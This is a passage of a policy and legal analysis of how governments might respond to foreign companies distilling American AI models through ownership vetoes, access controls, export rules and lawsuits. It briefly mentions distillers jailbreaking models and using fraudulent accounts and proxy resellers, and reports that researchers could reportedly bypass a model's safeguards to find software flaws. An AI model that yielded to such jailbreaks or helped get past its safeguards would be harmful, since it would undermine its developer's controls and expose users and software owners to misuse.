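Read literally, section 9 would also make every business subscription to software used in Britain a trigger event. Some of this breadth is workable, since the government chooses which events to call in and ministers can exempt further cases by regulation under section 11. But a court would still have a reason to prefer a narrower meaning.

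The broad reading is harder to apply to unauthorised distillation, because section 9 requires a person to acquire a right, and the developer's terms withhold the right to train a competing model on the answers. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so a company there that opens an account under a false identity may not have acquired any right that a court would recognise. The broad reading therefore works better against a known customer with a genuine contract than against the hidden accounts that Anthropic described.

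The procedure also favours the distiller. Buyers must notify the government before certain acquisitions of companies in 17 sensitive areas, including artificial intelligence, but the guidance confirms that nobody has to give notice of an asset acquisition. The government would therefore have to discover the API contract itself. It must then give the acquirer a notice identifying it by name, within six months of learning of the trigger event and normally within five years of the event itself. When a proxy service has mixed the distiller's requests with other customers' requests, the government may not know whom to name until long after the distiller has the answers.

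Once a company has copied a model through its outputs, there may be little for the government to undo. The government can block or unwind an acquisition, and if it unwinds a patent licence, the company loses its right to use the invention. But closing an API account doesn't remove what a student model has already learned. The government could order the company to delete the student, but it would struggle to enforce that order in China.

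When Parliament debated the bill, Nadhim Zahawi, a business minister, told MPs that the Secretary of State did not routinely expect to call in events involving assets, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 9* (2020). He wanted the asset power for use against hostile actors who seek sensitive assets "as an alternative to acquiring the business which owns them".

Distillation is an alternative of that kind. The government would have an arguable case for calling in a large API contract with a named foreign developer if it learned of the contract in time, but it couldn't rely on the Act to stop a covert distillation campaign.

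### Rolls-Royce's special share

A special share works through the company's constitution. The British government holds one in Rolls-Royce, whose nuclear business designs and makes propulsion units for submarines. Rolls-Royce's *Articles of Association* require the government's written consent for certain decisions, including any disposal of "the whole or a material part" of the assets of the nuclear business or of the group. The share carries no vote at shareholders' meetings and no claim on the company's profits.

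A part is material if its net asset value, or the price paid for it, is at least 25% of the net asset value of the nuclear business or the group. It is also material if it earns at least 25% of their average profits. The company must add connected disposals together, so it can't avoid the clause by selling a factory in pieces.

Suppose an AI developer adopted the same clause, with its model business in place of the nuclear one. Selling API access would not trigger it, because the developer disposes of nothing. It keeps the weights, and the model's answers didn't exist until the customer asked for them. Even if a court treated the answers as assets, the proceeds would fall far below the threshold. For a developer with net assets of $40 billion, a sale would have to bring in $10 billion to trigger the clause. At an assumed price of 10 cents each, the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed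 to three companies would have cost $1.6 million.

Rolls-Royce's clause covers one way of losing an asset without selling it. Any reduction in the group's percentage interest in a company it controls counts as a disposal, for example when that company issues new shares to an outsider. Such a reduction is material only if Rolls-Royce loses control of the company. But this protection applies only to changes in ownership, and a developer whose model's answers have been used to train a rival's model still owns the same percentage of everything it owned before.

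The clause suits a submarine reactor business because a company that sells a factory no longer has it. It would fit AI poorly even without distillation. If a developer licensed a copy of its weights abroad and kept the original, a court might not treat the licence as a disposal. The net asset value test also relies on the company's published accounts. If the developer had recorded its training spending as an expense, its most valuable model could be worth very little on its balance sheet.

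### The wider clause that Congress dropped

Congress once considered extending investment screening to technology transfers in which the foreign party buys no stake in the American company. In November 2017, Senator John Cornyn and nine colleagues introduced the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act to reform CFIUS. The bill's text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2017), would have added a new kind of covered transaction: an American critical technology company's contribution of "both intellectual property and associated support" to a foreign person "through any type of ...". For example, CFIUS could have reviewed an American chip designer's plan to lend patents and engineers to a Chinese joint venture, even if no shares in the designer changed hands.

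The bill exempted contributions made through "an ordinary customer relationship", but it didn't define the phrase and left the details to CFIUS regulations. A company that pays for API access appears to be an ordinary customer. But CFIUS could have argued that the exemption didn't protect a large covert campaign, because a company that controls thousands of fraudulent accounts isn't an ordinary customer.

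Even then, this broader proposal would probably have missed unauthorised distillation, because the rest of the clause would have been hard to satisfy. The developer had to provide support as well as intellectual property, and a distiller gets answers but no engineers to help it use them. The word "contribution" also suggests that the developer gives something willingly, which is hardly true of one whose terms forbid the training.

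Lawyers objected that the bill covered too much. A client alert, Squire Patton Boggs' *Proposed CFIUS Law Will Impose New Export Controls On US Businesses* (2018), warned that CFIUS would gain authority over technology transfers abroad, and over those within the United States if the recipient was an American organisation under foreign control. National Law Review's *Proposed CFIUS Law Will Impose New Export Controls US Businesses* argued that the clause would probably cover technology licences and joint development agreements. It added that CFIUS would probably refer a transfer of controlled technology to the export control agency that would have handled it anyway.

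The clause didn't become law. President Trump signed the reform in August 2018, and the Treasury's rules don't cover contributions of technology made without an investment. Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act as part of the same defence legislation, and the Treasury's definition of critical technologies includes the "emerging and foundational technologies" controlled under that act. CFIUS reviews investments in companies that hold sensitive technology, while export controls govern the transfer of the technology itself.

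The most likely reason for this division was to avoid duplication. The 2017 bill already let CFIUS exempt contributions if other laws dealt adequately with the risk, so its sponsors had foreseen some overlap. The reform also had a narrower origin than the clause suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA)* attributes it to concern about growing foreign investment, mostly Chinese, in American technology companies. Neither point proves why Congress dropped the clause.

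### The view that the veto protects the company and not the capability

The arguments for and against a veto are reconstructed here from the legal texts and the reported campaigns. The case against a veto is that a government blocks the sale of a sensitive company because it fears what the buyer could do with the technology. If a foreign company can train its own model to do the same things using the original model's outputs, the danger is the same whether or not it owns a share. On this view, a veto on the sale doesn't protect the capability if foreign companies can still get the outputs.

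Legislators have accepted much of this reasoning. American law once focused on foreign control, but the 2018 reform extended it to small investments that come with access to technical information. Britain included assets in its Act so that a hostile buyer couldn't avoid the veto by buying a company's technology instead of the company. Both measures address cheaper ways to get what a takeover would provide. Collecting a model's answers is cheaper still, and neither country's veto reliably covers it.

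Distilling a model would cost far less than buying control of the company that made it. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI is reportedly seeking, 51% of the company would cost about $714 billion. Even if a distillation campaign cost a thousand times the $1.6 million estimated above, to allow for engineers and computing power, it would cost about 0.2% of that. A foreign company that wanted only the model's abilities would have little reason to attempt a purchase, especially one it expected the government to block. The loss that the veto was meant to prevent would then occur without a purchase to veto.

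A sale is also easier to police than distillation. A company normally has one controlling buyer, who has to negotiate with the owners and, under a special share, get consent from the government, which can refuse or impose conditions. Distillers don't ask for consent, and several can copy a model at once. The American agencies accused six companies of distilling models from overlapping lists, and refusing one of them a takeover would not have stopped the other five.

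The veto may make matters worse by creating false confidence. A government that has given a developer money or political support in return for a special share may believe it has secured the technology, and put less effort into protecting the model's answers. This risk depends on how officials behave, and nothing in the legal texts shows that it would happen.

### The view that a sale transfers much more than the answers do

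The opposing view is that the veto still matters even though distillation avoids it. A buyer of the whole company gets everything that produces the model, while a distiller gets only samples of its output. Someone who buys only a copy of the weights falls between the two. The comparison below is inferred from how each route works.

| | Buys the company | Buys a copy of the weights | Trains on the answers |
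|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | All models, including old ones | The model sold | None, so it trains its own |
| Unreleased models | Yes | Only if the sale includes them | No |
| Training methods | Full records and code | Few | Only what the answers reveal |
| Staff | Those who agree to stay | None | None |
| Computing power | The developer's data centres and contracts | Needs its own to run the model | Needs its own to train and run a student |
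| Freedom to alter the model | Complete | Complete for its copy | Complete for the student, none for the teacher |
| Continued access | Not needed | Needed only for later models | Needed to learn from each new teacher |

The owner of a model's weights can run the original at full strength from the first day. It can also distil the model better than any outsider could, because it sees the model's output probabilities. An outsider has to start with a model of its own, and training may not close the gap. The White House memo of April 2026 acknowledged that the copies fell short of the originals.

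This favours distillers who are already good at building models. DeepSeek had V3-Base, a strong model, before it trained R1. An investment fund with plenty of money and no AI researchers couldn't do much with 16 million answers, but it could buy a leading developer and have a leading model the same day. A veto is most useful against this kind of buyer.

Unreleased models and training methods determine what a company can build next. A distiller can't query a model until its developer releases it, so the distiller starts each generation late. A model's answers reveal some of its reasoning, but little about how the developer chose its data, which experiments failed or how the training code works. CFIUS's definition of sensitive technical information includes "processes, techniques, or methods" that are not public.

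Staff are less certain to come with a purchase, because researchers can resign when a foreign company takes over, taking their knowledge with them. Still, the buyer has a chance to keep them, along with teams that have learned to work together. The buyer also gets the company's data centres and chip contracts. A distiller's own supply of chips limits how large a student it can train and how many customers it can serve.

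A distiller does, however, control its student completely. It can change the student's behaviour, release the weights or remove restrictions, and the teacher's developer has no say. An ordinary API customer can't do these things to the teacher. If the student is good enough for a particular purpose, the distiller has as much practical freedom as a buyer would for that purpose.

The student also keeps working after the developer closes the distiller's accounts. But to keep up, the distiller has to distill again whenever a better teacher appears. Moonshot's alleged move from GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5 between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 fits this pattern. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned about this kind of dependence, which a buyer would avoid by owning the source of the breakthroughs.

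A takeover can also do harm that copying can't. After distillation, the original developer still has its model and can keep serving its government and other customers. A foreign owner could withdraw the model, move the research abroad or read customers' prompts. Rolls-Royce's special share helps keep Britain's submarine propulsion business under acceptable control, and it would still serve that purpose if a rival learned to copy the product. Protecting a company is worthwhile in itself if the country depends on it.

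### How much the veto withholds

Both sides could agree on a simple way to measure the value of a veto. Let *S* be what a foreign company would gain by buying the developer, and *D* what it could gain by distillation instead. When the government blocks the sale, it denies the company only the difference:

Capability withheld = S − D

Suppose, for illustration, that the purchase would be worth 100 units to the foreign company. The veto withholds 70 units if distillation provides 30, but only 10 if distillation provides 90. The veto's value therefore depends on how much the company can get through distillation, not just on whether distillation is possible. The veto becomes less useful as *D* grows, but it becomes useless as a way to deny capability only when *D* reaches *S*.

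The veto can also change *D*, because a company that has lost its chance to buy may spend more on collecting answers. If that raises *D* from 30 to 50, the veto withholds 50 units instead of 70. The company would still be worse off than if the sale had gone through, but the government would gain less than it expected.

*D* varies from one ability to another, and a single total hides this difference, which is the most important one. Training on a model's answers may transfer much of its skill at a common programming task but almost none of its developer's ability to train the next model. The value of the veto therefore depends on which ability the government wants to withhold.

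If the government fears one dangerous skill, such as finding serious flaws in software, a single student model that learns it may be enough to cause the harm. The veto could withhold 70 units of everything else and still fail. If the government mainly wants its own country to keep a technological lead, the answers of today's model matter less, because a better model will soon replace it. The company that can build the replacement is then most worth protecting, and a veto over its sale does protect it.

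## The view that access should be controlled, whoever owns the developer

A company that wants to distil a model needs to use it, but doesn't need to own any part of its developer. Some researchers and legislators want the US government to decide who may use the most capable American models, and to punish companies that evade the rules. They include CNAS, the sponsors of two bills in Congress, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, in *AI Distillation Attacks* (IAPS, 2026). These proposals on distillation don't discuss ownership vetoes, so the argument that ownership is the wrong place to intervene is an inference from them.

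### The case for regulating access

As CNAS points out, distillation gets around the security measures that protect a model's weights. But a distiller still has to send prompts to a computer that runs the model. For the leading American models, that computer normally belongs to the developer or to a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), and the US government has authority over both.

An ownership veto withholds *S* − *D*, while an access rule is meant to reduce *D*, what a foreign company can gain by distillation. If a rule cut *D* from 30 units to 20, blocking a purchase worth 100 would withhold 80 units instead of 70. The rule would also limit gains from distillation when nobody was trying to buy the developer, as in the reported campaigns.

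Developers already close suspicious accounts, but they can't sanction the companies behind them, and they see only part of the traffic. A customer can use Claude through AWS, which promises not to share prompts and answers with the model's developer. Routing services such as OpenRouter forward requests under their own credentials and can divide one customer's requests among several providers. Proxy resellers like those Anthropic described, which CNAS calls transfer stations, often use servers in Hong Kong and Singapore. One, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its operating expenses, so it evidently expects to lose accounts.

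Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) argues that private defences can't stop distillation by themselves, because Chinese developers gain a great deal from it and risk very little. A government can make distillation riskier by cutting a distiller off from American chips, cloud services or banks. It can also penalise the resellers that supply distillers with accounts.

The advocates disagree about where to apply this pressure. CNAS would begin with the resellers. It wants the president to declare a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners. The government would then sanction the resellers and forbid American companies to serve named Chinese developers. It would freeze the developers' assets only if they kept distilling.

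IAPS emphasizes chips more, because a distiller needs computing power to train a student model on the answers it has collected. It wants the Commerce Department to consider distillation when deciding on chip exports. It also proposes barring federal agencies from using Chinese models, except for research and national security. It wants the law to treat identified distillers as participants in trade secret theft, which could expose them to a separate set of sanctions.

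Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides introduced a much milder bill in October 2026. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

### The White House memo and the bills in Congress

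In its April 2026 memo NSTM-4, the White House accused foreign entities of industrial-scale distillation. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) lists the memo's four commitments. The government would share information about distillers with American AI companies, help those companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. The memo imposed no penalties. IAPS criticised it for leaving out chips and for not specifying which legal powers the government would use. The day after the memo, according to Just Security, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

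The U.S. House bill, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), would go further. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced it on 15 April. It defines a model extraction attack as "the unauthorized extracting of a closed-source AI model's capabilities" to build or improve another model. The definition applies only if the distiller also gets around access controls, uses false or unauthorised credentials, or breaks terms of service that specifically forbid training on the outputs.

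Investigators could infer the distiller's purpose from the number and pattern of its requests, their focus on particular skills, the use of coordinated accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic relied on the same kinds of evidence in February. The definition also covers the previous section's test case, a foreign company that openly pays for API access and trains on the answers, if the developer's terms forbid the training.

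The bill's penalties apply only to foreigners. Any foreign company that carries out an attack becomes an "entity of concern," whatever country it comes from. An American company that broke the same terms would face no sanctions under the bill. That includes xAI, whose owner, according to OpenAI, has admitted that xAI trained models on OpenAI's output.

The government would have 180 days after the bill became law to identify attackers and the resellers that supply them with accounts. It would publish the attackers' names on an AI Model Extraction Attackers List. It could also put companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that American suppliers need a licence to sell to.

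The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (the BLADE Act, S. 5252) uses a nearly identical definition and differs mainly in its penalties. Its sponsors are two Republicans, Bill Hagerty and Tim Scott, and two Democrats, Andy Kim and Catherine Cortez Masto.

| | House bill, as introduced | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | A committee of agencies votes on whether to add attackers | Commerce must add every identified attacker |
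| Attacks that count towards listing | Those after the government's first assessment | Past and current ones |
| Freezing assets | The president may do it | The president must do it |
| How an attacker can escape penalties | The agencies or the president decline to act | The president certifies to Congress that a waiver is in the national interest |

Under the House text, the campaigns alleged so far wouldn't trigger a vote on the Entity List, but the president could freeze the companies' assets over them. The Senate text would require both penalties once the government had identified the companies as attackers.

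Just Security prefers the House approach because a president can bargain with an optional penalty, for example by delaying it while a Chinese developer closes its fraudulent accounts. An automatic penalty would leave the president less to offer. But the Senate bill's waiver would preserve some of this leverage and require the president to explain any leniency to Congress.

Both bills depend on ownership, which their sponsors may not have intended. Neither treats training as an attack if the model's owner has authorised it. If a Chinese company bought an American developer, it could authorise its own engineers to distil all the developer's models, and the bills would not apply. The bills would also stop protecting a model if a foreign company bought the model itself, because they cover only models that belong to Americans or American companies. Legislators who chose this form of access control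 would still need an ownership veto to prevent such purchases.

Neither bill had become law by the end of November. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 by 43 votes to 0 in April, after moving most of the State Department's duties under the bill to the Commerce Department. Just Security thought Congress might add it to the annual defence bill. On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. The Senate bill went to committee and appears to have gone no further. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

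### The Entity List and the decision on DeepSeek

The Commerce Department can add a company that distills models to the Entity List without a new law. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in 2025 a US interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the Trump administration had held off on listing them because it feared escalating tensions with Beijing.

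American officials had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations, so the decision wasn't a ruling on distillation. But it weakens the case for optional penalties, because a threat to list a company is less convincing after the government has approved a listing and then declined to carry it out.

Listing DeepSeek might not have stopped it from using American models. CNAS explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls, didn't regard answers delivered through an API as subject to its controls. An American developer might therefore still have been free to answer DeepSeek's prompts, even though an American supplier would have needed a licence to sell it a chip.

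### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

Commerce took the opposite position ten days after CNAS published that account. On 12 June 2026, it told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most powerful model, and Fable 5 was a version of it with extra safeguards for public use.

The Commerce Department imposed the export controls over possible misuse, not distillation. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the model's safeguards and use it to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), citing CNN, identifies the company as Amazon. Anthropic disputed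 how serious the problem was.

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for specified exports. The letter covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it couldn't exclude only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for all users worldwide.

On 23 June a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in federal court in Washington. Legion is based in the United States and makes software for lawyers, but some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. It had used Fable to develop its products. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" in its filing, which is quoted in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. It asked the court to cancel the order and block its enforcement, arguing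 in part that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority.

Commerce relaxed the order on 26 June, letting selected organisations, including their foreign employees, use Mythos. It also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The exemptions didn't cover Fable, the model that Legion used.

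Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Engadget, citing the Financial Times, writes that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks" in the models. Neither side described the technical changes. No ruling in Legion's case appears to have followed. A court could have dismissed the case once Commerce lifted the order, because nothing was left to block.

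For 18 days, Commerce had something close to a special share's right of consent over Anthropic's customers, though it owned no Anthropic stock. This had at best a limited effect on distillation. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a senior White House official accused Moonshot, three weeks after Fable's return, of secretly distilling it to build Kimi K3.

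### Whether API access is an export

American export controls cover commodities, software and technology. To apply them to Anthropic's customers, the Commerce Department had to treat a model as one of these items and a customer's use of it as an export. Mayer Brown considers both steps new.

Commerce had written controls for model weights in a January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce. That rule didn't cover the models themselves. Export regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and the June letter didn't identify any item for which Anthropic's models were required.

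Treating use as an export contradicted advice that BIS had given in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and had left on its website. Under that advice, a customer who uses software remotely isn't receiving an export unless the provider also transfers technology or source code. An API customer receives answers while the model stays on the provider's computers. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce may have meant to control only dangerous outputs, such as working attack code. However, the letter required a licence for any access.

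Commerce cited two sources of authority. The Export Control Reform Act allows it to place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows it to require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern about those services. But the firm says a licence requirement for every foreigner, regardless of country or purpose, is unprecedented.

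The Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) is further evidence against Commerce's interpretation. It would authorise BIS to regulate remote access to export-controlled items, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power. The evidence isn't conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that officials already claim. Even if the bill passed, Commerce would probably still have to show that a model was a controlled item before regulating API access to it.

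The Entity List's usefulness against distillers depends largely on whether API access legally counts as an export. If it does, an American developer would need a licence to answer a listed company's prompts. If it doesn't, listing mainly restricts the chips and other goods the company can buy.

Congress had still not passed the Remote Access Security Act when Commerce issued a rule on remote access to chips in mid-November. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that they know will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of processing performance (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Data centres that already provide this much access must get a licence within 90 days, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements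 On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

The November rule could make it harder for a distiller to rent the computing power to train a student, but it doesn't stop the distiller from collecting answers. The rule also depends on a disputed reading of the law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity wasn't subject to export controls, and had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing it needed new authority.

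### Objections to the definition

The two bills' definition of an attack could cover people who pose no threat. Suppose a student in Toronto trains a small translation model on 300 answers from an American model whose terms forbid this. The House bill sets no minimum scale, so the student would have carried out a model extraction attack, and the government could publish the student's name alongside DeepSeek's. Officials would have little reason to pursue such a case, and the House bill would let them decline to impose sanctions. Under the Senate bill, sanctions would follow automatically if the government identified the student as an attacker, unless the president granted a waiver.

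In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado supports the House bill but objects to its reliance on terms of service. These are private contracts that vary between companies and change often, so a developer could change what counts as an attack by editing the terms on its website. She would limit the definition of an attack to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction.

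Her definition would still cover the campaigns that Anthropic described, which used thousands of fraudulent accounts. But it would exclude a foreign company that opened an account in its own name and trained on millions of answers against the developer's terms. CNAS's own definition includes a requirement of scale. Adding one to the bills would protect the student without exempting those who distill openly on a large scale.

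Relying on developers' terms gives the bills' sponsors a simple way to tell legitimate distillation from the disputed kind: whether the developer permitted it. But a developer's commercial interests can differ from the government's security interests. If an American developer sold a Chinese company permission to distil its model, neither bill would treat the training as an attack. An export licence requirement could cover that sale, because it depends on the government's permission rather than the developer's.

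Maldonado also worries that the public list would depend on AI companies' accusations, which nobody had independently verified. She wants the government to publish a summary of the evidence against each organisation it names. The agencies' September warning supports her concern, because it accused DeepSeek of distilling Claude Sonnet 4.5 during a period that ended before the model's release. A similar error on a sanctions list could cut a company off from its suppliers. Just Security replies that the formal assessments would improve on the present evidence by examining how much each developer relied on distillation. That argument is weaker for findings the government keeps secret, and both bills allow a classified annex.

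### The cost to ordinary users

Access rules can burden many people who have nothing to do with distillation. Legion's Canadian programmers and Anthropic's American customers lost access to Fable because of a security flaw they hadn't caused. Some critics argued that the shutdown gave Chinese developers time to catch up, according to NDTV Profit. OpenAI agreed to a similar government request to limit the first release of its new models to trusted partners, but said such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

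The bills would be less disruptive because they target named companies instead of all foreigners, but they would still create work for American businesses. Just Security expects cloud providers to have to screen customers for links to listed companies. Freezing a Chinese developer's assets could also create legal problems for American firms that have built products on its freely available models. Just Security recommends transition periods and general licences to reduce the disruption.

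A narrow rule is also easier to evade. If it bans only six companies, one of them can buy access from a reseller that isn't on the list. To catch it, providers would have to check the identity of many more customers, including those who come through resellers, which would again add to the burden on ordinary users. The June letter instead covered every foreigner, and Anthropic could comply at short notice only by shutting out everyone.

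### The limits of American power abroad

American law can forbid an American company to serve a distiller, but it has much less influence over resellers and developers in other countries. CNAS cites a lawsuit that Microsoft brought in December 2024 against a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI models. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. Resellers that the government lists can also close and reopen under another name.

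CNAS suggests warning American providers about new resellers that share staff, payment channels or infrastructure with listed ones. It also wants the government to seek help from police and regulators in the places where resellers operate. This could raise resellers' costs, but enforcement is weak or uneven in some of those places.

The government has more leverage over the developers than over the resellers. American cloud platforms offer models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, and asset-freezing sanctions could end those arrangements. The harm from sanctions would depend on how much the developers value American customers and suppliers. A company that earns most of its money in China might accept the loss if distillation saved it enough time.

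Sanctions may also come too late. Once a Chinese developer publishes the weights of a student model, other developers can train on its outputs without sending any prompts to an American company. Just Security cites research that describes this kind of spread within China and concludes that rules aimed at particular companies can't easily reach it. Limits on chips would still restrict what other developers could train.

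## The view that learning from outputs is lawful competition

A company can usually buy a rival's product, study how it works and build a competing one without asking permission. If the same principle applies to AI, a developer can train a model on another model's answers, a practice called distillation, without consent from the other model's owner or a government. People who defend distillation this way disagree about how the developer may obtain the answers.

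Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has worked on the Allen Institute's Olmo models, writes in *The distillation panic* (Interconnects) that distillation is an industry standard. He objects to some of the ways Chinese companies get their training data, such as hiding who they are or jailbreaking a model (tricking it into ignoring its restrictions). He would call those methods abuse and use the word "distillation" only for the training. Sokhansanj (2026) likewise argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that the US government should pursue fraudulent accounts but not treat distillation as theft.

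China's Ministry of Commerce went further on 9 September 2026, the day after the American agencies' joint warning. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It also said the accusations had no legal basis and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them. Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* quotes the ministry's complaint that some American developers abuse their market power through "overly broad geographic restrictions" and other unfair terms. The ministry therefore objects to the rules that the distillers allegedly broke, but the published passages don't mention the false accounts.

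### What a developer would have to prove

There is still no clear legal precedent on whether distilling a competitor's model infringes intellectual property, as Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) notes. An American developer could try five kinds of claim.

| Claim | What the developer would have to prove |
|---|---|
| Copyright | It owns the copyright in something the distiller copied, such as code or text |
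| Patent | The distiller used an invention that the developer has patented |
| Trade secret | The distiller used improper means to get valuable information that the developer had taken reasonable steps to keep secret |
| Breach of contract | The distiller agreed to the developer's terms, broke them and caused a loss |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The distiller obtained information by using a computer without authorisation, or by entering a part of it that was off limits |

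### Copyright and patents

Sokhansanj rules out copyright as a basis for a claim against a distiller. The developer may own the copyright in its code, but a distiller never sees the code. The model's answers are a weak basis for a claim because American law doesn't recognise an AI system as an author, and copyright covers AI-generated text only where a person contributed enough of the authorship.

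Even if some answers qualified for copyright, the developers have given their rights away. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals, assign to the user any rights OpenAI has in the answers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* do the same for businesses, but only if the customer complies with the terms. Anthropic could therefore argue that it kept the copyright in any answers a distiller collected. That argument would help only if a copyright existed, and Anthropic assigns its rights "if any". It also agrees in the same clause that the customer "owns its Outputs".

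A copyright claim would be awkward for developers that defend their own training on books and web pages as fair use, since a distiller could raise the same defence. American courts might be less receptive to the distiller's defence, because they consider whether a use harms the market for the original, and a distilled model may compete directly with the model it learned from.

Patent law fits distillation no better. A developer might hold a patent on a training method, but a model's answers don't reveal how the developer trained it, and a distiller can imitate them with a different method. To get a patent, the developer would also have to publish the invention, which most developers would rather keep secret. According to Sokhansanj, the leading developers haven't claimed that distillation infringes their patents.

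### Trade secrets

A trade secret claim is difficult because any customer can get ordinary answers from the model. Anthropic's business terms make the claim harder still by classifying those answers as the customer's confidential information. Anthropic would have to explain how text it had agreed to treat as the customer's could contain its own secret.

Its best argument is that millions of answers reveal something that a few don't. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a federal appeals court let a trade secret claim proceed against a defendant accused of scraping life insurance quotes. Anyone could look up a quote online, but the defendant had allegedly collected enough to recreate a commercially valuable part of the plaintiff's database.

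Sokhansanj considers *Compulife* the outer limit of trade secret law and thinks distillation falls outside it. The case involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied software code. The database already existed, and each quote disclosed a small part of it. A model generates its answers on request, so collecting them doesn't recover a stored file in the same way.

The argument would be stronger if the distiller had recovered something the developer was hiding. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, says in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that using distillation to recreate a competitor's training data could count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means. The developer would need to show that the distiller had recreated its data rather than just produced similar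 data of its own.

Sokhansanj accepts that obtaining a model's hidden reasoning traces in full would change the analysis, but says there is no evidence that distillers have done so. Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's traces is evidence of an attempt, but doesn't show that the attempt succeeded. To show that, Anthropic would have to compare the reconstructed traces with the originals, because a model explaining a finished answer may write something quite different from its original reasoning.

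False accounts would help the developer prove one part of a trade secret claim, because federal law treats misrepresentation as an improper means of getting information. The same law treats reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by studying it) as a proper means. The developer would also have to prove that the information was secret. Sokhansanj mentions a recent suit that based a trade secret claim on jailbreaking. Observers thought the claim highly questionable, and the parties settled before the court could rule on it.

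### Breach of contract

Breach of contract is the most straightforward claim, because both developers expressly forbid the training. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement bars customers from using its answers to develop competing AI models, with some exceptions. Its current terms for individuals contain a similar ban. Anthropic forbids business customers to train competing models without its express approval, or to help anyone else do so.

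It isn't always clear which models compete. Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows customers to train summarisation tools but not general-purpose chatbots. But it also prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for models", which seems to rule out a summarisation tool trained on Claude's summaries.

Lambert gives a harder example. A developer uses GPT to create data for a small model that turns PDFs into clean text. The developer runs the small model on many documents, then trains a new language model on the results. Lambert asks whether the new model is distilled from GPT. A court applying OpenAI's contract would have to decide whether the developer had used GPT's answers to develop the new model.

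A developer that proved a breach might not recover much. Anthropic's business terms exclude lost profits and cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. At the assumed price of 10 cents an exchange, the 13 million exchanges attributed to MiniMax would have cost $1.3 million. If MiniMax had bought them directly within a year, the cap would limit Anthropic's damages to about that amount, even if Anthropic later lost many customers to MiniMax's model.

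Anthropic could try to escape its own cap on damages if the customer had lied, because California law governs most of its contracts outside Europe and restricts clauses that excuse fraud. OpenAI's business agreement is better suited to such a case because it lets OpenAI claim lost profits from customers who break the ban, and its cap doesn't protect a customer guilty of wilful misconduct. Both companies can also ask a court to order a distiller to stop, but they would struggle to enforce the order in China.

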